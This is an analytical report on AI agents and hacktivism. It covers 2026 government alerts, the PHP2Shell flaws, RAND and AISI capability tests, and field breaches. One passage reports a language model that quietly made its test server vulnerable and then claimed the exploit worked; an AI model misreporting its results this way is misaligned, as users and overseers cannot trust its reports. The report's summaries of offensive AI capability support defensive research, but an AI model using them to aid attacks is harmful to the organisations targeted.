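Hacktivists have also tampered with operational technology, and these cases fit the sceptical view least well. In April 2025, attackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for roughly four hours before anyone noticed. Nobody was hurt, and the head of Norway's police security service later blamed pro-Russian hackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found in its 2025 review that hacktivists had shifted towards low-skilled attacks on operational technology, according to CyberSmart's *6 key takeaways from the NCSC Annual Report 2025* (2025).

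The evidence for such incidents varies widely. The authorities confirmed the release of water in Norway and its size. Prosecutors have made detailed allegations about the American water systems and the Los Angeles meat plant, but the defendant denies them. Other cases rest only on the hackers' boasts. NoName057(16) never said which Czech boiler plant it had entered. In 2026, hackers claimed to control the pumps that protect Venice from flooding, but such a claim could mean anything from having a screenshot of a control panel to actually controlling the pumps. Counting boasts like these as attacks would greatly overstate the harm and give the groups the publicity they want.

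Even the confirmed cases support the sceptics in one respect, because the attackers did not need AI to find exposed control screens. An agent could find more of them sooner, but the remedy would still be to take the screens off the internet.

Ignorance has probably limited the damage hacktivists have done. The pro-Russian groups that the FBI, CISA and the NSA described in December 2025 often did not understand the equipment they were tampering with. An AI model can explain such equipment to someone who has never worked in a water plant. If hacktivists used one for that, each successful attack could do more harm even if they broke in the same way as before. No public case yet shows a hacktivist doing this, but a single serious accident could do more damage than thousands of defacements, so the record so far is weak evidence about the worst outcomes.

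### What governments concluded in late 2026

*Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert CISA issued on 1 December, strongly supports the sceptical view. The agency judged that the frameworks let attackers work faster, go after more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they target. It therefore recommends familiar defences: exposing fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates promptly, using phishing-resistant logins, giving each account as few permissions as possible and dividing networks so that one break-in does not open everything.

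CISA had responded to "numerous" incidents involving the frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attacks had affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

The NCSC had reached much the same conclusion a week earlier. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that none of the weaknesses involved were new. The agency judged that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The agents are also noisy, so they are easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that future frameworks might be stealthier. Swiss, Italian and German authorities issued similar alerts. *AI hacking frameworks are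 speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) summarises these alerts as describing familiar attacks that move faster and reach further.

Agreement among so many agencies is useful evidence because they see incidents that never become public. But they know most about attacks that defenders have detected, and noisy attacks are easier to detect than quiet ones, so official statistics will understate any stealthy use of agents. The agencies were also describing all kinds of attackers, mostly without separating out hacktivists. At least one hacktivist, GTG-50029, has exploited a WordPress flaw that nobody had publicly documented.

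The official position is less settled than these two statements suggest. On 1 December, the same day as CISA's alert, the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). Two AI models had just solved the hardest cyber range built by the UK's AI Security Institute. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC also warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that the UK faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

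These statements are compatible because CISA's alert and the NCSC's statement of 24 November concern what attackers were already doing, while the cyber range result and the warning about infrastructure concern what the best models can do and what may follow. Together they suggest that "faster, not different" accurately describes autumn 2026 but could soon be out of date.

### The PHP flaws as a test

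In October 2026, two flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs about 70% of websites, provided an unplanned test of the rival views. The flaws, soon called PHP2Shell, could let an attacker take control of a server without logging in. If agents can turn anyone into an expert, a wave of break-ins should have followed, because potential targets were widespread, the flaws were front-page news, and anyone with a subscription could ask a model for help.

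AI had helped create the danger. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that researchers had found the bugs in 2024, but nobody could exploit them, so they went unfixed. In 2026 the security team Calif used AI to help turn them into working exploits. Calif warned the foundation that maintains PHP, and the largest web hosts received fixes before the public release on 21 October.

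Ten hours after the PHP vulnerability was announced, Taylor (2026), in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*, counted "literally thousands" of supposed exploits on GitHub and found that most failed against an ordinary PHP installation. In some cases, the language model had made the test server vulnerable without telling the user, then reported success, and the user could not tell the difference. An unskilled hacktivist who can't check an agent's work may spend days attacking with a tool that could never have succeeded.

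Taylor wrote on a personal blog on the first day, but professionals found the same thing. Dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that none of the many attempts up to 23 October had succeeded. Most of the published code worked only in laboratory conditions, and a standard protection against this kind of flaw blocked it elsewhere. The security company VulnCheck found a way around the protection, but described the work as far from trivial.

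Two days later, on 25 October, a suspected China-linked group got past it and took over 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, including three in a network affiliated with the US government. The security firm Dream found that the attackers had built their own exploit, apparently with help from AI, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026). This apparently skilled group produced working code with AI, unlike the thousands of people whose AI-assisted exploits on GitHub failed. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, similarly attributed the growing risk to the use of AI by "sufficiently-skilled and knowledgeable individuals", as The Record reported.

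Mass break-ins still had not appeared by the end of the month. Whittaker, who had expected them, credits both the secrecy before the release and the difficulty of the flaws, and thinks the internet got lucky. The case may not generalise, because unskilled attackers with agents might have had much more success with an easier flaw, or one that leaked before the big hosts had installed the fix. The reports also do not show how many of those who tried were hacktivists.

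The episode disrupted many websites because government agencies and media organisations took services offline as a precaution. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, cautions that the downtime does not show that anyone had hacked them. Hacktivists who want attention might notice that a credible threat can close a website without an attack.

### How speed alone can add to harm

More attempts at the same success rate still mean more harm. Hacktivists accounted for nearly 80% of ENISA's 4,875 incidents, or about 3,900, and 2% of those disrupted a service, which is fewer than 80 in a year. Ten times as many attacks at the same rate would disrupt almost 800, or more than two a day. Even if sceptics are right that agents change nothing about a typical attack, the total could become a serious burden, particularly for the police and incident response teams who have to deal with it.

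Speed can also raise the chance of success, which the sceptical view assumes will stay roughly constant. CISA noted that agents try a wider variety of routes into each target. Suppose a poorly maintained organisation has 20 ways in, each with a 5% chance of working. A person with time to try one will get in 5% of the time. An agent that tries all 20 will get in about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), without using any new techniques. At a well-maintained organisation, where each route might have a 0.1% chance, trying all 20 raises the odds only to about 2%. Real routes are not independent, but persistence still helps most against organisations that have neglected their security.

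Many small organisations are in that position, and they are slow to install updates. On 22 October, the day after the PHP fixes came out, more than 41 million internet-facing PHP services were still running affected versions and about one million had a fixed one, according to figures from the security company Censys that Greig cites. One day is too short to judge anyone's diligence fairly, but an attacker with an agent can use that day, and people who run a charity's website in their spare time may not hear about the update for months. In an earlier forecast, the NCSC judged that by 2027 AI tools would almost certainly increase the volume of attacks on systems that lack the latest security fixes.

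The Cambridge studies also predate capable agents. Their main finding was that people lost interest, but an agent can keep running after its user does. For example, a volunteer who attacks ten sites a day and gives up after two weeks would make 140 attempts. With an agent that attacks 100 sites a day for six months, the same person would make about 18,000. Speed accounts for a tenfold increase, and the longer run, which doesn't require anyone to stay motivated, accounts for roughly another thirteenfold. The second factor could well be smaller in practice, because someone has to pay for the model and look through the results, and a bored person might switch the agent off. Even so, future surges of hacktivism may last longer than the few weeks they lasted in 2022 and 2023.

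Agents can multiply attacks more easily than the attention those attacks get. Defaced shop websites stop being news once there are many of them, so a hacktivist who can deface a thousand may find that nobody cares. That could discourage some hacktivists, but it could also push others towards targets that still make headlines, such as hospitals or water plants, so it is not clear that this should reassure the sceptics.

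The sceptical case is weakest on personal data. Leaked data stays exposed after disrupted services recover, and neither ENISA's 2% nor the Cambridge counts measure leaks. The second Cambridge study mentions a similar harm from the war in Gaza, when the hacktivist group AnonGhost made a fake version of an app that Israelis use for warnings of incoming airstrikes. The fake app sent many false warnings and secretly collected users' personal information, without taking any website down. Agents are well suited to sorting and matching stolen records, as GTG-50029's searchable database of political sympathisers showed, so they could increase this kind of harm even without getting better at break-ins. The claim that agents mainly add speed is therefore much better supported for floods and defacements than for leaks.

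### Defenders' own agents

Defenders can use agents too, and if they gain as much as attackers do, the extra attempts may achieve little. Popular AI reports that AI helped defenders test the fixes during the PHP episode. According to Futurescot, the NCSC's longer-term vision is for "red" agents to look for weaknesses in an organisation's own systems and "blue" agents to detect and contain attacks as they happen.

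For now, the agency expects attackers to benefit more. Martin reports that David Chismon, an NCSC technology chief who co-wrote its November statement, has warned that autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) adds that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that mistakes do more harm to defenders. If an attacker's agent crashes a target's server, the attacker loses very little and can move to the next target. If a water company's own agent misread a log and shut down a pump, it would cause the kind of disruption hacktivists want. A person therefore has to check the agent's planned actions, which causes a delay that attackers can avoid.

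Better agents also do not help an organisation that has nobody to act on what they find. AI is uncovering old flaws faster, and Whitehouse has told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates for many products at once. A large web host has staff for this. The PHP Foundation, whose software most of the web depends on, is short of money, and Whittaker notes that it is getting more bug reports but has about the same number of contributors. A village water utility or a small think tank may have one part-time technician, or a contractor who set up the system years ago and has left.

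Hacktivists can usually make their point with whichever victim is easiest, whereas espionage groups often go after well-defended organisations because those hold the secrets they want. In both Cambridge studies, most defacers attacked the weak sites they could find. Defensive agents at banks and ministries would therefore do little to stop them. The organisations most exposed to faster hacktivism would gain more from having someone set up automatic updates and take their control screens off the internet, neither of which requires an AI agent.

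## What tests and field data show about how much agents help

Some people expect agents to turn hacktivists into serious intruders, while others expect them mostly to make hacktivists faster. The two groups disagree first about attackers with little skill and little money. Settling that disagreement requires measuring how much AI helps these attackers (their "uplift") by comparing people who work with AI to a group that works without it.

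Most cyber tests measure what an agent can do alone, which is cheaper than testing with human participants and easier to repeat whenever a new model comes out. The results were once a poor guide to what amateurs could do with a model, because amateurs could not get nearly as much out of it as expert testers could. That changed during 2026, when agents began to need much less direction.

### A randomised trial with novices

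Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, directly measured how much AI models help people hack. They work at RAND, a non-profit research institution, and ran the trial for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted hacking challenges. Only half had access to AI models, which included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The models gave advice as chatbots, and the participants did the hacking themselves.

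The challenges were capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzles, in which organisers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a deliberately vulnerable system. Producing the flag shows that someone has broken in. RAND linked its puzzles into three attack chains of increasing difficulty.

Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technically trained participants. The estimates for finishing a whole chain were generally not statistically significant, so chance could plausibly explain them.

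This is weaker evidence against uplift than it sounds. If about half of the participants were novices, each group would have about 39 people, and the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be around 20 percentage points. A trial this small could easily miss an 18-point gain, which would matter a great deal if thousands of volunteers shared it.

Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the AI gave people some mix of basic skills and the motivation to carry on. The Cambridge studies of the wars in Ukraine and Gaza found that hacktivist volunteers tend to lose interest within weeks, so a tool that gets beginners past the frustrating early stage might keep some of them going.

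Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants, though neither figure was statistically significant. The comparison covers only people who finished, so if AI helped some weaker participants to finish slowly, the figures would understate how much time it saved everyone else. Refusals slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model decline to answer, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-up messages.

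### The same challenges with agents

The trial's results were out of date soon after it ended. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20 in model fees. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and humans stepped in only to deal with stuck processes. People in the trial had a chatbot and up to eight hours, and almost none solved the harder challenges.

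RAND changed the model and the way of working at the same time, so the retest can't show which change caused the different result. This hardly matters for forecasting what hacktivists will do, since anyone who installs the software gets both.

However, the retest included no novices, so it did not measure uplift. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could now get the same results, and think it reasonable to assume that unskilled people can exploit many unpatched systems now or very soon. The inference is fair for puzzles but less secure for real targets, because the agent can confirm its success in a CTF by submitting the flag. On a real system, a novice may not be able to tell whether the agent's attack has worked, as happened with the PHP flaws.

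Two other sources cover people working with agents, though neither randomly assigned who used them. The training company Hack The Box ran NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of the 120 teams using AI agents solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of the 958 human-only teams. Teams chose which side to enter, so the AI teams may have been keener or more experienced.

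Accounts differ on which teams benefited most. According to Help Net Security, the AI teams' advantage in solve rate was largest among lower-ranked teams. Mitchell (2026), in *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies*, reports from the same data that AI teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks overall and up to 4.1 times as many among elite teams, with weaker outcomes for less skilled ones. Both could be true if an agent helps a weak team get its first few solutions and a strong team finish many more. In that case, agents would enable more hacktivists to carry out some attacks, but would increase output most for groups that already had skilled members, such as the Cyber Partisans.

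The most detailed study of a single beginner, *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner, 2026), followed an undergraduate with no hacking experience who used an agentic framework on challenges from a national competition. The framework let the student try many strategies and spend little time on each. Schachner also found problems of trust and dependency. One student cannot show an average effect, but CISA also described attackers in the field using agents to try many approaches quickly.

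### From puzzles to real flaws

A capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle always has a solution, and the solver knows it, whereas real attackers spend much of their time on systems that may have no usable weakness. Each puzzle is also self-contained, so CTFs test single skills but not the ability to combine them.

Within those limits, difficulty is no longer much of an obstacle. AISI sorts its short cyber tasks into four levels, and tasks at the hardest, expert level usually require more than ten years' experience. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates on expert-level tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both models from spring 2026. Their immediate predecessors scored around 50%.

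Some tests get closer to reality by recreating flaws that have caused actual breaches. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, describes one in which researchers built ten scenarios from well-known incidents, such as exposed databases and badly configured cloud services. An experienced human solved each first to confirm that it was a fair challenge. AI agents then solved nine of the ten, sometimes for a few dollars per attempt. The researchers had given them a specific objective, so the test covered exploiting a weakness more than choosing where to look for one. That limitation matters less for hacktivists, who can point an agent at every organisation in a country and pursue any that turn out to be weak.

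### Simulated networks

Cyber ranges test whether an agent can combine the separate steps of an attack into a complete one. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the 32-step attack on it. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in the computing power a model used during the attack added about the same amount of progress, and the researchers saw no sign of a plateau.

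The International AI Safety Report 2026 stated early that year that AI systems "cannot reliably execute long, multi-stage attack sequences" without humans, according to TechInformed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that by May, a new version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

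Booz Allen, a US government contractor that works on cyber operations, has reported the same rapid change in its own tests. In an early round, only one of 18 models could carry out a whole attack. By the autumn it had tested 30 models, and its *Cyber Weapon Index* shows that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 took full administrative control of the test network in every attempt, across two scenarios. Booz Allen argues that the United States should master offensive AI and could expect to be paid for that work, but its results agree with AISI's.

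Ranges have a serious shortcoming. No staff watch for intruders and there is no penalty for setting off an alert, so a modest success rate is worth much more than it would be in practice. An agent that succeeds in 30% of attempts has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five (1 − 0.7⁵). On a range, failed attempts only use up computing time. In a company with a security team, the first failure might alert someone who then blocks the agent's way in.

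AISI's attacks also start inside the network, so its ranges don't test initial access. AISI can have developers switch off the filters that normally block dangerous use, which the public can't do. Its results therefore show what a model can do, and an ordinary user would get less from the same model.

Agents cost little to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Two open-weight models were cheaper: GLM-5.2 cost an estimated $46, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $1.19. The cheaper models did not get as far. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of The Last Ones and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not a leading cyber model at the time.

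### How long a task an agent can finish

AISI also estimates "time horizons", which combine many separate results into one trend. Researchers record or estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then calculate the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon, for example, was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months, which implies a little under threefold growth a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which implies nearly sixfold growth a year.

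Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, by so much that the test could barely measure them. AISI's suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even though AISI caps computing to keep results comparable. When a model passes every task, the method can show only that its horizon is longer than the longest tasks.

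An eight-hour horizon applies to tasks like those in the suite, not to any eight hours of a hacker's work. For well over half of those tasks, the time a human would need was estimated by experts rather than measured. The 80% threshold is also stricter than many hacktivists need. A spy with one chance at a target needs reliability, but someone defacing whichever websites turn out to be vulnerable can accept failing most of the time, so agents may have become autonomous enough to be useful to such hacktivists well before the headline figures suggested.

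### What attackers have done with agents

Unlike tests on cyber ranges, field cases involve real defenders and attackers with something to lose. But they have no control group, and they become public only if someone detects the attack.

In October 2026 the security company CrowdStrike described four groups whose agents chose actions and ran commands on victims' systems. Two had built sophisticated harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools, and two used simple ones. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the groups with simple harnesses still broke into "numerous organizations". CrowdStrike concluded that the budget for model use, more than engineering, is the main barrier to running such campaigns at scale. It warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become much more dangerous within a year.

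The finding about harnesses is solid, but it doesn't show that the people using them were unskilled. An experienced hacker might choose a simple harness because a good model no longer needs a better one. The warning about low-skilled hackers is a forecast, and the company that made it sells protection against them.

CrowdStrike's other figures suggest very fast adoption. Its head of intelligence, Adam Meyers, told SiliconANGLE that the company had tracked about 26 adversaries using agents in 30 days, more than in the whole year before. Part of the rise may come from better detection, since analysts now know what an agent's activity looks like. SiliconANGLE mentions hacktivists among the users, but the count doesn't show how many of the 26 were hacktivists.

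In Google's best-known case, a financially motivated group used several agents working together to collect thousands of other organisations' login credentials in less than six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, said criminals "will gravitate to attacks that are faster than we can respond to". Speed is also very useful in a hack-and-leak, because the attackers have succeeded once they have copied the data. Hacktivists who flood websites with traffic don't need to act faster than defenders can respond.

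Another case was also notable for its breadth. Claims Journal reported in February 2026 that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices across dozens of countries.

Some evidence suggests that agents or models also add new techniques. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, the first such exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a mass scale, but Google may have stopped them by finding it first. The exploit bypassed a second login check, so it worked only for someone who already had a valid password. The same report found that attackers most often used language models for research and troubleshooting, as other users do.

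### What the Mexican records show

The breach of nine Mexican government bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026 gives the most detailed view of how a person and an agent share the work. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's records. Gambit's counts, as listed by VPNCentral, include 1,088 prompts from the attacker, 5,317 commands that the AI executed and 34 sessions on victims' live systems. Claude Code generated and ran about 75% of the remote commands.

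Those figures average about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. The agent did most of the typing, but a person gave it a new instruction every few commands, so it was far from running unattended. The campaign needed someone who knew, or could work out, what to ask for next.

The AI may have made more difference after the break-ins than during them. The attacker built a tool that passed stolen data from 305 internal servers to an OpenAI model, which produced 2,597 structured reports. Reading that data by hand would take one person months. Thieves often steal far more data than they can use, so a tool like this increases the harm of a break-in, even though it doesn't make breaking in easier.

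Gambit also recovered 20 exploits, each for a different publicly catalogued vulnerability. It argued that ordinary measures such as installing updates, changing passwords and dividing up networks would have limited the attacker. The techniques fit the official view that agents speed up familiar attacks, but the harm does not if Gambit's figures are right. Live Science cites its count of 15.5 million vehicle records, in addition to the taxpayer data.

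Mexico's tax authority and its national electoral institute both dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media, though they have an obvious reason to do so. A second company, the industrial security firm Dragos, examined more than 350 of the recovered files and confirmed a significant break-in at a water utility.

The number of attackers is unclear. Gambit's report describes one person, but VPNCentral cites earlier coverage in which the company described a small group, probably fewer than five. Gambit saw no clear link to a state and no obvious financial motive. The attacker's skill before using AI is also unknown, so, as with GTG-50029, nobody can calculate how much AI helped.

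### When more attempts outweigh a lower success rate

In most of the field cases, attackers went after many targets and succeeded with few. Whether that causes more expected harm than a careful attack on a few targets depends on the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm per success. The figures below are illustrative.

| In one month | By hand | With agents, same harm per success | With agents, less harm per success |
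|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 20 | 400 | 400 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Successful break-ins | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Harm per success | $50,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected harm | $100,000 | $400,000 | $80,000 |

In the middle case, the agents are one-fifth as likely to succeed at any one target but attack 20 times as many, so expected harm rises fourfold (20 × 1/5). The success rate would have to fall to 0.5%, one-twentieth of the rate by hand, to cancel out the extra attempts. Agents increase expected harm whenever the product of the three ratios is greater than one.

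The last column shows how the sceptics could still be right. If agents mostly break into small sites that hold little of value, harm per success might fall to a fifth of what it was. Total harm would then be 20 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8 times its previous level, despite four times as many victims.

A real campaign gives some idea of plausible success rates. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that used the ARTEX framework with DeepSeek and another commercial model. EconoTimes' *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (2026) adds that the campaign ran for 11 days from 17 October and targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed follow-on activity at nine of them, a success rate of at most 4.5%, although some successes may have gone unconfirmed. To match those nine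 in the same 11 days, an attacker who succeeded with one target in three would have had to attack 27 organisations, which a team might manage by hand but one person would struggle to do.

Money limits the number of attempts, as CrowdStrike noted. If each attempt cost as much as one of AISI's range runs, 200 attempts would cost $17,000 with Claude Opus and $238 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Most volunteers could afford DeepSeek at that scale but would need stolen API keys to use Claude Opus. DeepSeek is the weaker model, but because it costs 71 times less, it would produce more break-ins per dollar unless its success rate were more than 71 times lower. Real attacks may use far more or far less computing than a range run, so these totals are useful only for comparing the two models.

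A rise in the number of successful attacks can also increase the harm each one does, because victims stay offline for longer when they can't find help. In November 2026, executives at three large security companies said that some organisations seeking emergency help after a breach had been turned away. EconoTimes notes that there is no evidence that AI caused the overload.

### What carries over to hacktivists

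None of the tests involved hacktivists, and few of the field cases did. How well the results apply to them depends partly on whom they attack. The lack of defenders on test ranges matters less for a local charity or a village water utility than for a major bank, because nobody watches the smaller organization's network at night or, in many cases, at all. Hacktivists tend to attack whoever is easiest to reach. AISI's results, which come from small networks without defenders, may therefore overstate the danger to hacktivists' typical victims less than the danger to better-defended organizations.

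AI Risk Explorer's *An Inflection Point in AI-Led Cyberattacks* reports that in tests from 2025, language models using a specialist toolkit called Incalmo fully compromised five of ten simulated networks and partly compromised four more. Without the toolkit, they failed almost completely. An amateur could not have built Incalmo, so the results reflected its designers' skill more than what an amateur could do. The need for expert-built tools is now a much weaker reason to doubt that agents help amateurs, because RAND's retest used an ordinary coding agent and plain instructions, and anyone can download frameworks such as ARTEX.

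Access to the best models is a stronger limit. AISI's most impressive results came from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to restricted users. Most hacktivists have to use public models that may refuse their requests, stolen keys that may stop working, or open-weight models, which are some months behind the best models. The contrast between GTG-50029's campaign on stolen keys and BOSSAI's on weaker local models suggests that this choice matters. The latest test results are therefore a better guide to what most hacktivists will have in a year or less than to what they have now.

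The results carry over least well to operational technology. Mythos Preview completed AISI's industrial range, but this was a simulation without defenders, and an attacker who gets into a real control system may still not know how to cause a particular physical effect. The best field evidence comes from the Mexican water utility, which serves the Monterrey area. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker entered the utility's office network and asked Claude to map it. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment and no real knowledge of it. Claude recognised one server as a gateway to the control systems, rated it a valuable target, read the manufacturer's documentation and tried a large number of passwords. None worked, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker got any further.

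Dragos concluded that current models add no new abilities specific to industrial systems but make those systems easier for intruders to notice. The company sells monitoring for industrial networks and could gain from public fear, so its judgement that those fears have run ahead of the evidence carries some weight. Still, the case should worry anyone who relies on hacktivists knowing little about industrial systems. Only a single password protected the controls. This attacker came across them by accident, but a group that wanted to shut off a city's water would have told the agent to look for them.

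Tests that hold effort constant can't show whether agents would lead more people to start hacking or to continue. Participants in a trial have a set task, a set time and no risk of arrest, whereas hacktivists can stop whenever they get bored or frightened.

### A trial that could settle the dispute

There is still no larger version of RAND's trial that uses defended networks, and agents instead of chatbots. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests with active defenders, but acknowledge that these are much more complex and expensive to build and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. AISI has said it is adding active defences to its ranges.

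For the results to apply to hacktivism, the simulated victims should resemble the organisations that hacktivists attack. Some might have a part-time technician who reads alerts in the morning, and others a proper security team. Researchers would randomly assign people with no hacking experience to work alone, with a chatbot, with an agent on a commercial model with its normal safeguards, or with an agent on an open-weight model. They would also test people with technical training, to see whether agents help beginners catch up or mostly help people who already have skills. Everyone would get the same small budget.

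The trial should also measure attempts, successes and harm separately. Participants would choose how many networks to attack and when to give up. The trial would last several weeks instead of eight hours, so that boredom could affect those choices. Assessors who did not know each participant's group would score the damage from each break-in.

To detect a rise in novices' success rate from 5% to 15%, researchers need about 140 people per group, given the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real effect. A study with four groups of novices would need 560 people, plus the technically trained participants, which is many more than RAND had.

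People who expect agents to create serious intruders would be right if novices using them broke into defended networks several times as often per attempt, or did much more damage per break-in. If novices only made more attempts, even ten times as many, and their success rate and damage per break-in hardly changed, the sceptics would be right. A mixed result is quite possible, with large gains against neglected networks and almost none against well-run ones.

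Estimating how many hacktivists will take up agents requires counts from the field, including failed campaigns, because even a perfect trial could not measure adoption. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that model developers and threat analysts build a widely accessible database linking AI misuse to malicious activity. If it recorded every politically motivated attempt that developers detect, not just the notable ones they now publish, researchers could work out whether GTG-50029 was one of ten such hacktivists or one of several hundred.

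## The case that states gain most, and how attacks are traced

Some of the most damaging "hacktivists" of the past decade worked for governments. People who think states will gain most from AI agents therefore worry more about what governments can now do while posing as volunteers than about what real volunteers can now do. Trials can measure how much an agent helps novices, but they can't identify who is behind a hacktivist's Telegram channel.

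### A more believable cover story

An intelligence service already has skilled people to direct agents, a list of targets, money for good models and little reason to fear arrest. In the NeuroGrid contest, agents raised output most among elite teams, which suggests that skilled people get more from the same software than beginners do. Spies also know which of a foreign ministry's stolen emails matter and when to use them, whereas an activist may publish them all.

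States may gain more from deniability. Ten years ago, if self-described patriots had claimed to have emptied a well-defended government network, experts would have replied that volunteers couldn't do it. That reply is weaker now that GTG-50029, one person using stolen API keys, has broken into at least 14 organisations. A government can carry out a serious attack and let a hacktivist persona claim it, and nobody can dismiss that claim at once. Anthropic concluded from its 2026 cases that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

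Some arithmetic shows how much investigators lose with that clue:

odds after a clue = odds before it × how much likelier the clue is if a state did it

If AI agents let volunteers carry out attacks that once took a state team's skill, the same attack becomes weaker evidence that a state was responsible. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose states carry out one in five of the attacks that hacktivists claim, so the odds that a state is behind any one of them start at 1 to 4. If a state team is 50 times as likely as volunteers to show a certain level of skill, an attack at that level has odds of 50 to 4, or a 93% chance of being the state's. If agents let volunteers reach that level much more often, and the ratio falls to 3, the odds drop to 3 to 4, or 43%.

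However, agents may add less to states than to anyone else, because states already had skilled hackers and their front personas worked before agents existed. The loss of this clue can also hurt a government, because a rival may blame it for something that independent activists did.

Some supporters of this view cite a claim that agents run "90%" of state attacks. The figure seems to come from Anthropic's November 2025 estimate that AI did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work in the GTG-1002 campaign. That estimate covers only one group's campaign, and nobody has measured what share of state attacks use agents.

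### State teams that already use agents

Two campaigns linked to China in autumn 2026 show more clearly how states use agents. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) describes one by Storm-0940, a group the company considers aligned with the Chinese state. ("Storm" is Microsoft's label for groups it is still trying to identify.) The group used the ARTEX framework in an attack on ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other organisations' computers, and then entered customers' cloud accounts. According to The Hacker News, its agents tried to sign in to the cloud systems of more than 2,250 organisations. Burke (2026), in *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI*, puts the rate at 2,900 attempts a minute.

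Most of the attempts failed, but in several cases the group went from first targeting an organisation to holding privileged access in less than three hours (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents*). A second security company, Huntress, examined its own data on the attack. *AI, Scripts, Operator* describes a person steering scripted tools, which is consistent with Microsoft's account and a reminder that the agents did not work alone.

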